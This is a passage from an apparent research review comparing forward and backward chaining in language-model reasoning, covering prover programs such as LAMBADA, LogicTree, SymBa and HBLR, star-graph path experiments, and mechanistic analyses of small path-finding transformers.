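The program gives the goal only to the verification module, not to the model that makes the inferences. The search is still goal-directed because the program uses the goal to rank facts and rules. Before the search, it puts facts with the same subject as the goal first, and among these it ranks facts higher if they overlap with more rules. It then ranks the applicable rules by how much their wording overlaps with the goal's. A shared subject or predicate scores 0.25, and a shared pair of subject and predicate adds another 0.5.

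Opedal and colleagues found that word overlap can be misleading when irrelevant statements resemble the question. LogicTree, however, uses word overlap only to decide the order in which it tries things. A bad ranking wastes steps, but it can prevent a proof only if the program reaches its limit of 80 calls.

He and Roy compared the proof accuracy of LogicTree and several other methods on 1,790 problems, checking the proofs by hand. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tree of Thoughts is another forward tree search, but its branches don't share what they have derived. ParaRules is a version of ProofWriter that crowdworkers rewrote in more natural language, and the PrOntoQA problems have four hops. The overall figure for LogicTree without the shared store is calculated from the five results and the size of each dataset.

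| Dataset | LAMBADA | Tree of Thoughts | LogicTree without store | LogicTree | LAMBADA: calls | LogicTree: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNLI | 68.0% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 22.9 | 45.6 |
| ParaRules | 73.3% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 96.3% | 21.2 | 9.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 93.5% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 99.0% | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| ProofWriter | 86.7% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| RobustLR | 88.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 25.6 | 13.8 |
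| All problems | 81.6% | 83.1% | 87.9% | 95.6% | 21.5 | 20.3 |

LogicTree beat LAMBADA by 14 percentage points overall. Removing the shared store lowered LogicTree's score by 7.7 points, more than half of that lead, so memory seems to matter at least as much as direction. Tree of Thoughts, which searches forward without a shared store, was only 1.5 points ahead of LAMBADA, and the lead was similarly small with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. LAMBADA was ahead on PrOntoQA and behind on ProofWriter.

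In the same study, LAMBADA still outperformed Selection-Inference, which scored 70.4% with GPT-4o. But plain chain of thought scored 72.0%, so a better language model had closed part of the gap with LAMBADA that Kazemi and colleagues measured with PaLM.

He and Roy also examined individual steps in 100 ProofWriter problems. LAMBADA selected relevant premises better than Tree of Thoughts did, as its designers would expect, but made more mistakes using them. He and Roy suggest that models are better at forward inferences because the texts they learn from mostly argue from premises to conclusions. The two programs use different prompts and break the task down differently, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

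### Does backward search need more steps?

On average, LAMBADA made slightly more calls than LogicTree and clearly more than Tree of Thoughts, which made 15.7. He and Roy give three reasons why backward search needs more steps:

- A forward solver can use each conclusion immediately, even if the branch that produced it fails. A backward solver doesn't know whether its subgoals are true until it reaches the facts, and a failed branch leaves nothing to reuse.
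- When a goal can be true, false or unknown, a backward solver has to look for a proof of the goal and a proof of its negation. A forward solver simply compares each conclusion with both.
- Suppose a goal requires Dave to be blue and cold, with *m* rules that conclude "blue" and *n* that conclude "cold". A backward solver has to explore *m* × *n* combinations. A forward solver that knows Dave is blue and cold, with *m* and *n* rules that start from these facts, has only *m* + *n* rules to apply.

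The first reason doesn't account for LAMBADA's cache, which stores proved subgoals. In step 4 of the Dave example, the program proved "Dave is kind" before turning to "Dave is young". If it had then failed to prove "Dave is young", it could still have reused its proof of "Dave is kind". The subgoals still unproved when a branch fails are of no use, whereas every conclusion reached by forward chaining is true.

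Problems with an "Unknown" label take more work because the solver has to consider both rules that support a statement and rules that support its negation. LAMBADA selects both kinds of rule together instead of running two complete searches, then uses its sign agreement module to tell them apart.

The third doesn't apply to LAMBADA. It looks for one proof of "Dave is blue", trying at most *m* rules, and then for one proof of "Dave is cold", trying at most *n*. If the second search fails, the program stops without looking for other proofs of "Dave is blue", since they wouldn't help prove that Dave is cold. The total is again at most *m* + *n*. The number of combinations matters only if the solver needlessly tries them all, or if the subgoals share an unknown, as in "someone is young and that person is round".

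LAMBADA didn't consistently need more calls than LogicTree either. With all three language models, it made fewer calls on three of the five datasets. Its overall average is higher because ParaRules, where LogicTree needed fewer than half as many calls, contributes a third of the problems. If each dataset counted equally, GPT-4o would average 22.4 calls with LAMBADA and 24.9 with LogicTree.

Guiding the search had a larger effect. LogicTree ranks facts and rules by word overlap. When He and Roy replaced this ranking with a random order, LogicTree needed 47.0 calls per ProofWriter problem instead of 23.5, and its proof accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.7%. Without the ranking, forward search made more than twice as many calls as LAMBADA on this dataset. Having the language model do the ranking helped less than word overlap, with 30.6 calls and 94.8% accuracy.

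### SymBa and the missing parts of backward chaining

Backward programs can differ from each other as much as from forward ones. Lee and Hwang (2024), in *SymBa*, argue that LAMBADA leaves out part of the classical backward-chaining algorithm. In one of their examples, Charlie is cold if someone is both young and round. Alan is young, and Bob is young and round. A Prolog-style solver first tries Alan, finds that he isn't round, and goes back to try Bob. LAMBADA checks "someone is young" and "someone is round" separately, so it doesn't ensure that the same person is both.

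In this example LAMBADA still gets the right answer. In another, it has to decide whether Danielle is Harry's niece. It finds that Danielle is the daughter of Dale and that Harry is the brother of Kenneth, and declares the goal proved, although Dale and Kenneth are different people. For the same reason, it can't pass a number from a subgoal back up to the goal, so it can't do arithmetic.

SymBa uses a symbolic solver to control the search. The solver starts with an empty database. Whenever it can't prove a goal, it calls a language model, which looks in the problem text for a fact or rule that could prove that goal and translates it into logical notation. The solver checks that the statement matches the goal, adds it to the database and tries again. The solver also keeps track of variables and returns to earlier choices when necessary.

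With GPT-4 Turbo, SymBa answered 79.8% of ProofWriter questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for LAMBADA. On PrOntoQA, where each proof concerns a single individual, the two were nearly equal at 96.3% and 96.0%. The ProofWriter gap comes largely from negation. LAMBADA answered 4.7% of questions correctly when the proof involved a "not", but it did better than SymBa on proofs without one (73.2% against 59.6%).

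Lee and Hwang's own version of LAMBADA may understate how well the original performs. Kazemi and colleagues' program handled a negated goal in the Dave example, and its sign agreement module was nearly perfect when they tested it separately. The breakdown by question type also implies an overall accuracy of about 62% for LAMBADA, not the 69.7% that Lee and Hwang report. He and Roy's version, run with GPT-4o, reached 86.7% on ProofWriter when scored on proof accuracy, a stricter standard. The models and samples differ, but the spread shows how much a result for "backward chaining" can depend on the implementation.

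Lee and Hwang also removed parts of the solver while keeping the language model and the backward direction the same. This gives a cleaner measure of what those parts contribute. Birds-Electricity is a dataset in the style of ProofWriter, and CLUTRR contains questions about family relations in short stories.

| Program | ProofWriter | Birds-Electricity | CLUTRR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 69.7% | 83.4% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
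| SymBa | 79.8% | 94.4% | 84.3% | 63.8% |
| Without backtracking | 76.3% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| Without passing on variable values | 80.5% | 92.2% | 68.3% | 0.0% |

Backtracking added more than 10 points on two of the datasets. Tracking variables added 16 points on CLUTRR but made no real difference on ProofWriter, where it is rarely needed. Arithmetic was impossible without variable tracking. These gains are comparable in size to the differences between forward and backward programs.

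SymBa's solver also handles steps, such as breaking goals down, for which LAMBADA calls the language model. On 300 ProofWriter questions, LAMBADA cost about $222 and took 24 hours, while SymBa cost $27 and took a little over an hour. Chain of thought cost $8. LAMBADA and SymBa reason in the same direction, so the eightfold difference in their cost came from how they divide the work between code and model.

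### Changing direction at a fork

A program can switch direction during a search. Bi-Chainer (Liu, He and Song, 2024) does this when it has several options. It then searches depth-first from the other end and uses the intermediate results as guidance.

The Max problem shows how this could help. A forward solver has to choose between "vumpus" and "zumpus" at the first step. If it switches to the goal and works back from "dull" to "tumpus" and then "vumpus", it can pick the right rule. But the backward search may also face a fork, and in this problem it could reach "lorpus" first.

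Liu and colleagues report that their program is more accurate on four datasets than programs that work in one direction, with more accurate intermediate steps and fewer model calls. This fits the classical argument that the better direction depends on the branching factor, which can change during a search. LogicTree also mixes directions to some extent, since it works back from a rule to its missing premises, though it looks for them only among statements it has already established.

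### HBLR and a closer test of direction

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, comes closer to comparing the two directions on equal terms. It presents a program called HBLR, short for Hypothesis-driven Backward Logical Reasoning. HBLR first translates the theory into logical notation, but only where the language model is confident of the translation, so on average about 16% of the text stays in ordinary English. The model then assumes that the conclusion is true and works back towards premises that would support it. A verification module checks the steps and revises faulty ones. Unlike SymBa, HBLR has no symbolic solver, so the language model does all the reasoning.

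Li and colleagues compared HBLR, which reasons backward, with a variant that has the same verification module but reasons forward by chain of thought. With GPT-4, HBLR was more accurate on all five datasets, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The difference was largest on ProofWriter (89.4% against 81.2%) and smallest on PrOntoQA (99.4% against 95.4%).

The forward variant already scored considerably higher on ProofWriter than ordinary chain of thought, which scored 68.1%. The change of reasoning strategy therefore accounts for about 8 points of HBLR's total lead of about 21 on this dataset. Selective translation had about as large an effect as direction did. Across the five datasets, it scored 7.2 points higher than leaving everything in English and 4.7 points higher than translating everything.

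Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The backward version uses a different kind of prompt, built around an explicit hypothesis and stopping conditions, so some of the gain could come from that structure. The researchers also scored only the final answers, and more accurate answers don't guarantee better reasoning. In Kazemi and colleagues' test, backward chains of thought had similar label accuracy to forward ones but much worse proofs.

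It is also unclear how faithfully HBLR chains backward. In its published pseudocode, each step produces a new statement from the theory and the current hypothesis. The program answers "False" if that statement contradicts the theory and "True" if it supports the theory. Otherwise, the statement becomes the next hypothesis. If the new statement is a premise for the hypothesis, "False" can be wrong, because the hypothesis may be true even when that premise is false. McGinness and Baumgartner's top-down prompt contains the same mistake, since Sam might swim without being a bird.

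The new statement could instead be a consequence of the hypothesis. A contradiction would then refute the hypothesis, but agreement with the theory wouldn't prove it. Either way, one of the two answers is unreliable unless the verification module catches the error. A complete backward search must also be able to return to an earlier choice, but the pseudocode follows a single line of hypotheses and has no step for going back.

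Li and colleagues also measured wasted work by removing the unnecessary steps from GPT-4's correct solutions and calculating how much of the text was left. On ProofWriter, 81.6% of HBLR's reasoning was essential, compared with 59.1% for SymbCoT, a forward method that translates the whole theory. This is what one would expect from a search that starts at the goal, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

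Stronger models leave these programs less room to help on the simpler benchmarks. With DeepSeek-R1, ordinary chain of thought scored 99.6% on PrOntoQA and HBLR scored 99.7%. HBLR still led on the other datasets, but the overall runner-up was now ordinary chain of thought rather than a method that translates everything into logic.

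## Transformers trained to write proofs forward or backward

The programs in the previous section control a language model from outside. Researchers can also train one copy of a model on proofs that all run in one direction, and another copy on the same problems with the proofs reversed. Most of these experiments use artificial problems and small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

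### Four ways to write one proof

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues made the first direct comparison of this kind in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020). They used CLUTRR, the family-relation puzzles that Lee and Hwang later used to test SymBa. A puzzle of level *k* has *k* facts that link *k* + 1 people in a chain. The model has to work out how the people at the two ends are related, which takes *k* − 1 inferences. In one level-3 puzzle, Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. The puzzle doesn't state the rules for combining relations, so the model has to learn them in training.

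The researchers wrote the proofs in four formats:

| Format | Conclusions, in the order written |
|---|---|
| Short, forward | Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Betty's granddaughter. |
| Short, reversed | Florence is Betty's granddaughter. Gregorio is Betty's grandson. |
| Exhaustive, forward | Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Natasha's sister. Florence is Betty's granddaughter. |
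| Exhaustive, reversed | Florence is Betty's granddaughter. Florence is Natasha's sister. Gregorio is Betty's grandson. |

Each sentence also names the two premises it combines. The exhaustive proof records a forward-chaining search that combines any two known facts until the answer appears. Here it reaches the answer through Natasha, so it never uses its conclusion about Gregorio.

Gontier and colleagues' experiment compares the order in which proofs are written more than it compares search methods. They call the reversed formats backward chaining, but the exhaustive reversed proof is a forward search copied out from its last line to its first, and the short one shows only a successful derivation. Knowing the goal also does little to narrow the search in these puzzles, because the answer depends on every fact in the chain.

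The models had 2.5 million parameters for stories made of template sentences and 3.5 million for more natural stories written by crowdworkers. Gontier and colleagues trained them on 300,000 puzzles of levels 2, 4 and 6, and tested them on 10,000 puzzles at each level from 2 to 10. For comparison, they also trained models to answer without a proof.

In a first attempt with CLUTRR's original data, models scored about 99% on the levels they had trained on and about 0% on the others, where most of the names had not appeared in training. The researchers therefore drew all names from a pool of 20, so that every individual fact in the test had appeared in training. But only 16% of the complete level-2 proofs had appeared in training, and none of the longer proofs had.

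### Better answers from worse proofs

Forward proofs were valid more often than reversed ones, in both the short and the exhaustive format. But models that wrote reversed proofs gave more correct answers, except with exhaustive proofs of the crowdworkers' stories. On template stories, the model that wrote no proof tended to answer more accurately than all the others. The models hadn't trained on levels 3, 5 or anything above 6. All of them had trouble above level 6, while at levels 3 and 5 most answered template puzzles well but struggled to write valid proofs.

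Gontier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to where the answer appears in the proof. A model is more likely to get the first sentence of a proof right than the last, and a reversed proof has the answer in its first sentence. The model can then copy the answer from there, even if it makes mistakes in the rest of the proof.

They tested this by supplying the correct proof and asking only for the answer. Reversed proofs were still generally more useful. The answer's position in a reversed proof depends only on the length of the story, whereas in a forward proof it also depends on the length of the proof. As the puzzles got longer, the models more often failed to copy the answer from the supplied proof, which is a failure to find the right place in a text rather than a failure of logic.

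Position may be only part of the explanation. The first sentence of the short reversed proof uses "Gregorio is Betty's grandson" as a premise before any other sentence has established it, so the model has to work out both this relation and the final answer internally before writing the sentence. Writing a reversed proof is therefore close to answering without a proof, which also worked well. In a forward proof, the answer comes after all the other steps, and a mistake in any of them can carry over to it. Gontier and colleagues warn that a model may produce its proof separately from the computation that gives the answer.

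A much larger model, with 145 million parameters, did almost no better than the small one when both wrote short reversed proofs, and it did not beat the small model that wrote no proof. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the crowdworkers' stories, it again answered better with reversed proofs than with forward ones.

### A path with one difficult step

The order of writing matters far more in a task from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The model receives a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a start node, and has to write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal.

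Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and the edges are 9→4, 7→8, 3→9, 2→5, 7→3 and 8→2. These edges form two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→2→5, but the list doesn't group them by arm or put them in order.

| Step | Path written from the start | Path written from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 8? Edges lead from 7 to both | 9, the only node with an edge to 4 |
| 2 | 9, the only node that 3 leads to | 3, the only node with an edge to 9 |
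| 3 | 4, the only node that 9 leads to | 7, the only node with an edge to 3 |

Before it writes anything, the model has to choose between 3 and 8, either by tracing the path back from 4 to 9 to 3 or by following an arm forward to see where it ends. In an arm of 20 nodes, counting the start, the trace back from the goal covers 18 edges. If the model instead writes the path backward from the goal, each step takes a single lookup. The taxonomy of species and genera has the same asymmetry.

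Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples for each graph size, then tested them on new graphs of the same size. The table shows the share of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained on ordinary text. The last column shows results for a different training method, explained below.

| Arms | Nodes per arm, with start | Guessing an arm | Forward | Reversed | Forward, path hidden in training |
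|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With ordinary forward training, GPT-2 Large did no better than picking an arm at random. Reversing the path made the task easy. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a network with a different design, showed the same contrast, except on graphs with 20 arms, where both failed in either direction.

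### A shortcut learned in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame *teacher forcing*, the standard way of training language models, in which the model learns to predict each token of a training text from the correct tokens before it. When it has to predict 9, it has already been given 3, so it only needs to look up the edge from 3. This shortcut works for every step but the first, and the model can learn it without searching for the goal. The researchers call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its coach's involuntary cues.

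To check whether the models used the shortcut, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. On graphs with up to 10 arms, all three models then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

This leaves only the first step from which the model could learn to search. But GPT-2 Large also stayed at chance when the researchers trained it to predict that step alone, so the step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. This is because the correct answer gives no information about the intermediate steps. If the model had 10 possible operations for each of four backward steps, it would have 10,000 combinations to try. A combination with three correct operations would be no better than one with none, since the trace would still end at the wrong node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to learn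 the step can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the path. They acknowledge an exception for a model that tends to repeat the same operation, which would have only 10 combinations to try.

They also tried hiding the path during training by replacing its tokens with dummies, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large solved three of the five graph sizes this way, as the table shows. On the graph with five arms, it learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked back from the goal, although it still output the path in forward order. The small transformer, however, solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none.

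Reversing the text helped with star paths but made proofs worse in CLUTRR. Each step in a reversed star path depends only on one edge from the prompt and the node just written, whereas a reversed CLUTRR proof opens with a sentence that relies on conclusions the model hasn't yet written. Backward text is therefore easier to produce only if the model can work it out one step at a time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects other tasks in which an early token depends on a later one, such as writing a story with a planned twist. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

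### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund, in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, replied that transformers can learn the task with teacher forcing in alternative settings. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then extended the reply to standard models that write from left to right. Several small changes to the training were each enough:

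- masking or replacing some of the path's nodes in the input
- training the model to rank all the upcoming nodes, so that it learns about more than the next one
- placing the goal at a random point along the arm
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on a kind of branching tree, then testing on stars.

Frydenlund argues that all these changes expose the model to smaller versions of the same problem, so it can learn the search gradually. To find the first step, the model has to trace back only one edge if the goal is two edges from the start, and two if the goal is three edges away. The shortcut can't be the sole cause of the failure, because it is still available when only the goal's position or the length of the arms varies.

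The task became learnable when each arm's edges appeared in forward order, even though they were mixed with edges from other arms. This type of transformer can carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the edges are in random order, it has to learn one procedure for edges that come before the edges they connect to and another for edges that come after. This limitation could also contribute to the premise-order effects that Chen and colleagues found in much larger models.

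In another experiment, the model wrote notes before the path. It easily learned the task when the training notes listed the correct arm from the goal to the start. When the notes could list the arm's nodes in any order, the model succeeded in only some runs. It could have used the same backward order but didn't discover it. When the notes had to pair the first node of each arm with the last, only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The model could often name one end of an arm but not follow the edges to the other. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is reconstructing the arm, not planning which one to take.

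None of these methods kept working as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund tested only graphs with two to five arms of up to 15 nodes. The results show that next-token training can teach this kind of search, but they don't show that it does so efficiently.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A model can also be trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models this way but still had them write one token at a time when tested. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data the model received. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

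To test whether multi-token prediction helps only by blocking the shortcut, Huang and colleagues built trees that branch at every intermediate node, so that the previous node no longer determines the next. On these trees, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, as expected if the shortcut had been limiting it. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so it must also help in some other way.

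Huang and colleagues proved this other benefit for a simplified two-layer transformer and a star with two arms of three nodes. The additional prediction trains the first layer to focus on the goal, and the second layer can then find the node with an edge to the goal. The model thus computes backward from the goal to choose a forward step. The proof covers only one backward step, but Huang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a standard eight-layer model on larger stars.

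In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction models with four heads failed on a star graph with five arms of length five. Only a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly, which fits Frydenlund's success with ranking.

### When the graph is in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to memorise one large star graph. It learned every edge separately and the complete paths to some of the goals. At test time, the prompt contained only a goal whose path was not in the training data, and the model had to write the path to it from the start node. It succeeded even on massive graphs, although ordinary training fails on small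 ones when the graph is in the prompt.

The model stores each node as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. After training, nodes a few edges apart had similar positions, even if they had never appeared together in an example. The model could therefore find the first step by looking for the neighbour closest to the goal, without tracing the whole arm. This works like the distance estimate in A* search. Direction still mattered in one respect, because on large graphs the model had to memorise each edge both forward and backward.

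### A proof for paths in trees

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, showed mathematically how a transformer can learn to write in both directions if it has room for intermediate steps. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The transformer in the proof has only one layer and receives the edges of a tree, the root and a goal, which is one of the leaves.

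To write the path from goal to root, the model repeats one operation. It compares the current node with the child in every edge, selects the edge that matches, and moves to that edge's parent. A single *attention head*, a part of the network that decides how much weight to give each input, is enough. In the idealised solution, a matching edge gets a score of α and the other *n* inputs get 0, so the share of attention on the correct edge is

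e^α / (e^α + *n*)

With 31 other inputs, this share is about 3% when α is 0, 83% when α is 5, and 99.9% when α is 10. Training starts with α at 0 and gradually increases it until the model selects almost exactly one edge at each step.

The path from root to goal is harder to write because a parent can have several children. The model therefore writes the path from goal to root first and then reverses it. For the earlier star, which is also a tree, it would write 4, 9, 3, 7 and then 3, 9, 4. This takes two attention heads, one to find the next edge and one to track the phase and switch it when the trace reaches the root. After the switch, the model retraces the edges it has just written, so it does not have to choose between branches.

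Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds these solutions under the following assumptions:

- All training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth, at least 3, with randomly chosen node labels and a random leaf as the goal.
- The vectors that represent different nodes all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so no two nodes look alike.
- Each edge enters the model as a single input that contains both its parent and its child.
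- The researchers fix part of the network in advance, and the remaining weights start at zero.
- Training minimises the average error over all possible training trees, and the target text contains every intermediate step. For the root-to-goal task, it also marks the phase of each step.
- The root-to-goal proof additionally requires sufficiently large trees and small adjustments to the weights.

Under these conditions, the error approaches zero, and the model can also find paths in trees of other shapes whose labels come from the same set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training steps needed to reach an error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε for the goal-to-root path and 1/ε^(3/2) for the root-to-goal path. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the root-to-goal task takes longer to learn. In a small experiment with 1,024 random test trees, whose nodes had up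 to three children, the error on both tasks approached zero.

The theorem shows that a very shallow network can learn the search when the training text includes the backward trace. It doesn't show that a model would learn to work backward by itself, and Frydenlund's models failed to do so when their notes didn't specify the order. Yang and colleagues contrast their one-layer model with deeper transformers, which can trace a path backward across their layers and write only the forward path.

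## The algorithms found inside small path-finding transformers

Researchers can examine the computation inside a transformer with only a few layers to learn whether it finds a path forward or backward, which the written text can't show. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, examined a small model that writes paths through trees from the root to a goal, and found that it works back from the goal before writing each step. Another group later found that models trained on more general graphs use a different algorithm, which fits neither forward nor backward chaining.

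### How researchers recover an algorithm

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an *activation*, and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and another part of the layer then processes each position separately. Most language models have a *causal mask*, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The activation at the last position determines the next token.

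The attention weights show where a position may have received information from, but not what the information was or whether the output depended on it. Researchers can investigate what the information was by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as which node is the goal, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations probably contain that information. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the network may never use it. A complex probe may also compute the property itself, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

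*Activation patching* tests whether the output depends on a particular part of the network. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations of that part with those from another input, and let the rest of the computation continue. The effect of the part S is

effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M measures the output, for example by how much the right node outscores a wrong one. A large effect shows that the output depends on S. The absence of an effect is less conclusive, because another part of the network may contain the same information.

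*Causal scrubbing* tests a more specific hypothesis about what an activation represents. Researchers replace the activation with one from another input that should represent the same thing under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should stay equally good. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the result on a scale where 1 means the replacement did not hurt performance and 0 means the model did no better than giving every token the same probability.

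### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer to find paths in 16-node trees where no node had more than two children. The prompt listed the tree's 15 edges, followed by the goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf, which is a node without children. The model had to write the path from root to goal immediately, without writing notes first. It had a causal mask, six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are about 2 × 10^20 possible trees by the researchers' formula.

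The star from the previous section is a small tree and can illustrate the mechanism. Its arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→2→5, and the path must go from 7 to the goal, 4.

1. The first layer gathers the edges. For the edge 9→4, it copies 9 to the position of 4, which then contains both ends. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the model will write the next node.
2. At the last position, the second layer looks for the edge that ends in 4 and copies its other end, 9.
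3. The third layer looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies 3.
4. The fourth layer looks for the edge that ends in 3 and copies 7, which is the current node. The trace reached 7 through 3, so the model writes 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this *deduction heads*. The first layer gathers the edges, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five for this six-layer model.

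Probes confirmed the first step. At the position of an edge's lower node, a probe's F1 score for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. At the upper node's position, the score reached only 0.19, because the upper node comes first in the prompt and the mask prevents it from receiving information about the lower one.

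The researchers tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They took pairs of trees that had the same node at a certain height above the goal and replaced a head's output in one tree with its output in the other. For example, if two trees share the node three edges above the goal, the fourth layer's head should produce the same result in both, even if the trees otherwise differ. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance, which is an unusually clean result. Barez and colleagues say the mechanisms researchers identify in networks typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

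The model writes these paths forward, but its computation is goal-directed and runs backward. Trees favour this direction, as in Yang and colleagues' proof, so the result doesn't show that transformers tend to work backward in general.

Ordinary training worked on these trees, although it failed on star graphs. One likely reason is that the goals are at different distances from the root. Varying the goal's distance also made the star task learnable in Frydenlund's experiments.

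### When the goal is more than five edges away

In one tree from the paper, the root is 9 and the goal is 11. The two branches are:

- 9→7→8→14→4→3→2
- 9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11

The model must first choose between nodes 7 and 1. Five steps up from node 11 reach only node 15, which is three edges below node 1.

The model gets further by climbing from several nodes at once, using positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges. The researchers call these *register tokens*. The first layer copies a node to each of these positions, and the following layers climb from there. The model then joins stretches that overlap. In this tree, three climbs of three edges each could cover the whole path, going from 11 to 6, 6 to 13 and 13 to 9.

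The extra climbs mostly start from default nodes. For example, the register token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared in the prompt yet. The goal can't influence the choice because it comes after the edges in the prompt, so the mask hides it. These climbs therefore follow edges backward without being goal-directed. The model uses the goal only later, when it joins the stretches.

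After the fourth layer, a probe could read the expected stretches from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that. The model evidently uses the extra climbs when the main one is too short.

It also has a fallback in the last two layers, which raises the scores of the current node's children if they are not leaves. Every edge lowers the score of its lower node and raises the score of its upper node, except that the edges leading down from the current node have no effect. The scores then change as follows:

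- A leaf elsewhere in the tree loses, because it is only ever the lower end of an edge.
- An intermediate node elsewhere gains and loses about equally.
- A child of the current node gains if it has children of its own, since nothing lowers its score.
- A child of the current node that is a leaf neither gains nor loses.

The model also lowers the scores of nodes already on the path, which discourages it from going back.

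This heuristic looks one step forward and doesn't use the goal, but it works well on long paths. In a tree of 16 nodes, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf. The heuristic wouldn't help with the choice between 7 and 1, however, because neither is a leaf.

The backward climb alone therefore can't explain the model's behaviour on longer paths. When the researchers applied causal scrubbing to these paths, assuming that the last two layers continued the climb, the model produced wrong answers with high confidence.

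The analysis also covers only one trained network and only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the edges were shuffled in the training prompts. Brinkmann and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to a network's settings led it to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. A node in these graphs can have several parents as well as several children, so a solver may have to choose between edges whether it searches forward or backward. The model received the edges, a start node and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers mainly analysed models with six layers and one attention head per layer, on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

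These models learned to search from every node at once. The position for each node stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, the position copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and combines the two. In a graph that consists of the chain a→b→c→d→e, two of the sets could grow like this:

| Stage | Set stored for a | Set stored for c |
|---|---|---|
| Edges gathered | b | d |
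| After one merge | b, c | d, e |
| After two merges | b, c, d, e | d, e |

In the second merge, a's position gains two nodes at once because c's set already covers two steps. The distance covered can double with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Saparov and colleagues call this *path merging*.

To test whether the models work this way, the researchers changed individual attention weights and observed which changes affected the output. They then altered the input's node names and positions to see what information each important attention operation relied on. Finally, they traced this information through the layers and kept only the operations that contributed to the answer. They counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the final prediction.

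The researchers applied this test to 2,000 problems. Path merging explained almost all of them in models that had learned the task, but not in an untrained network, so the method doesn't find the pattern in every network. The models could also be using other algorithms or shortcuts. They didn't always merge the largest sets available, perhaps because they had more layers than their training problems required.

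### Why path merging has no direction

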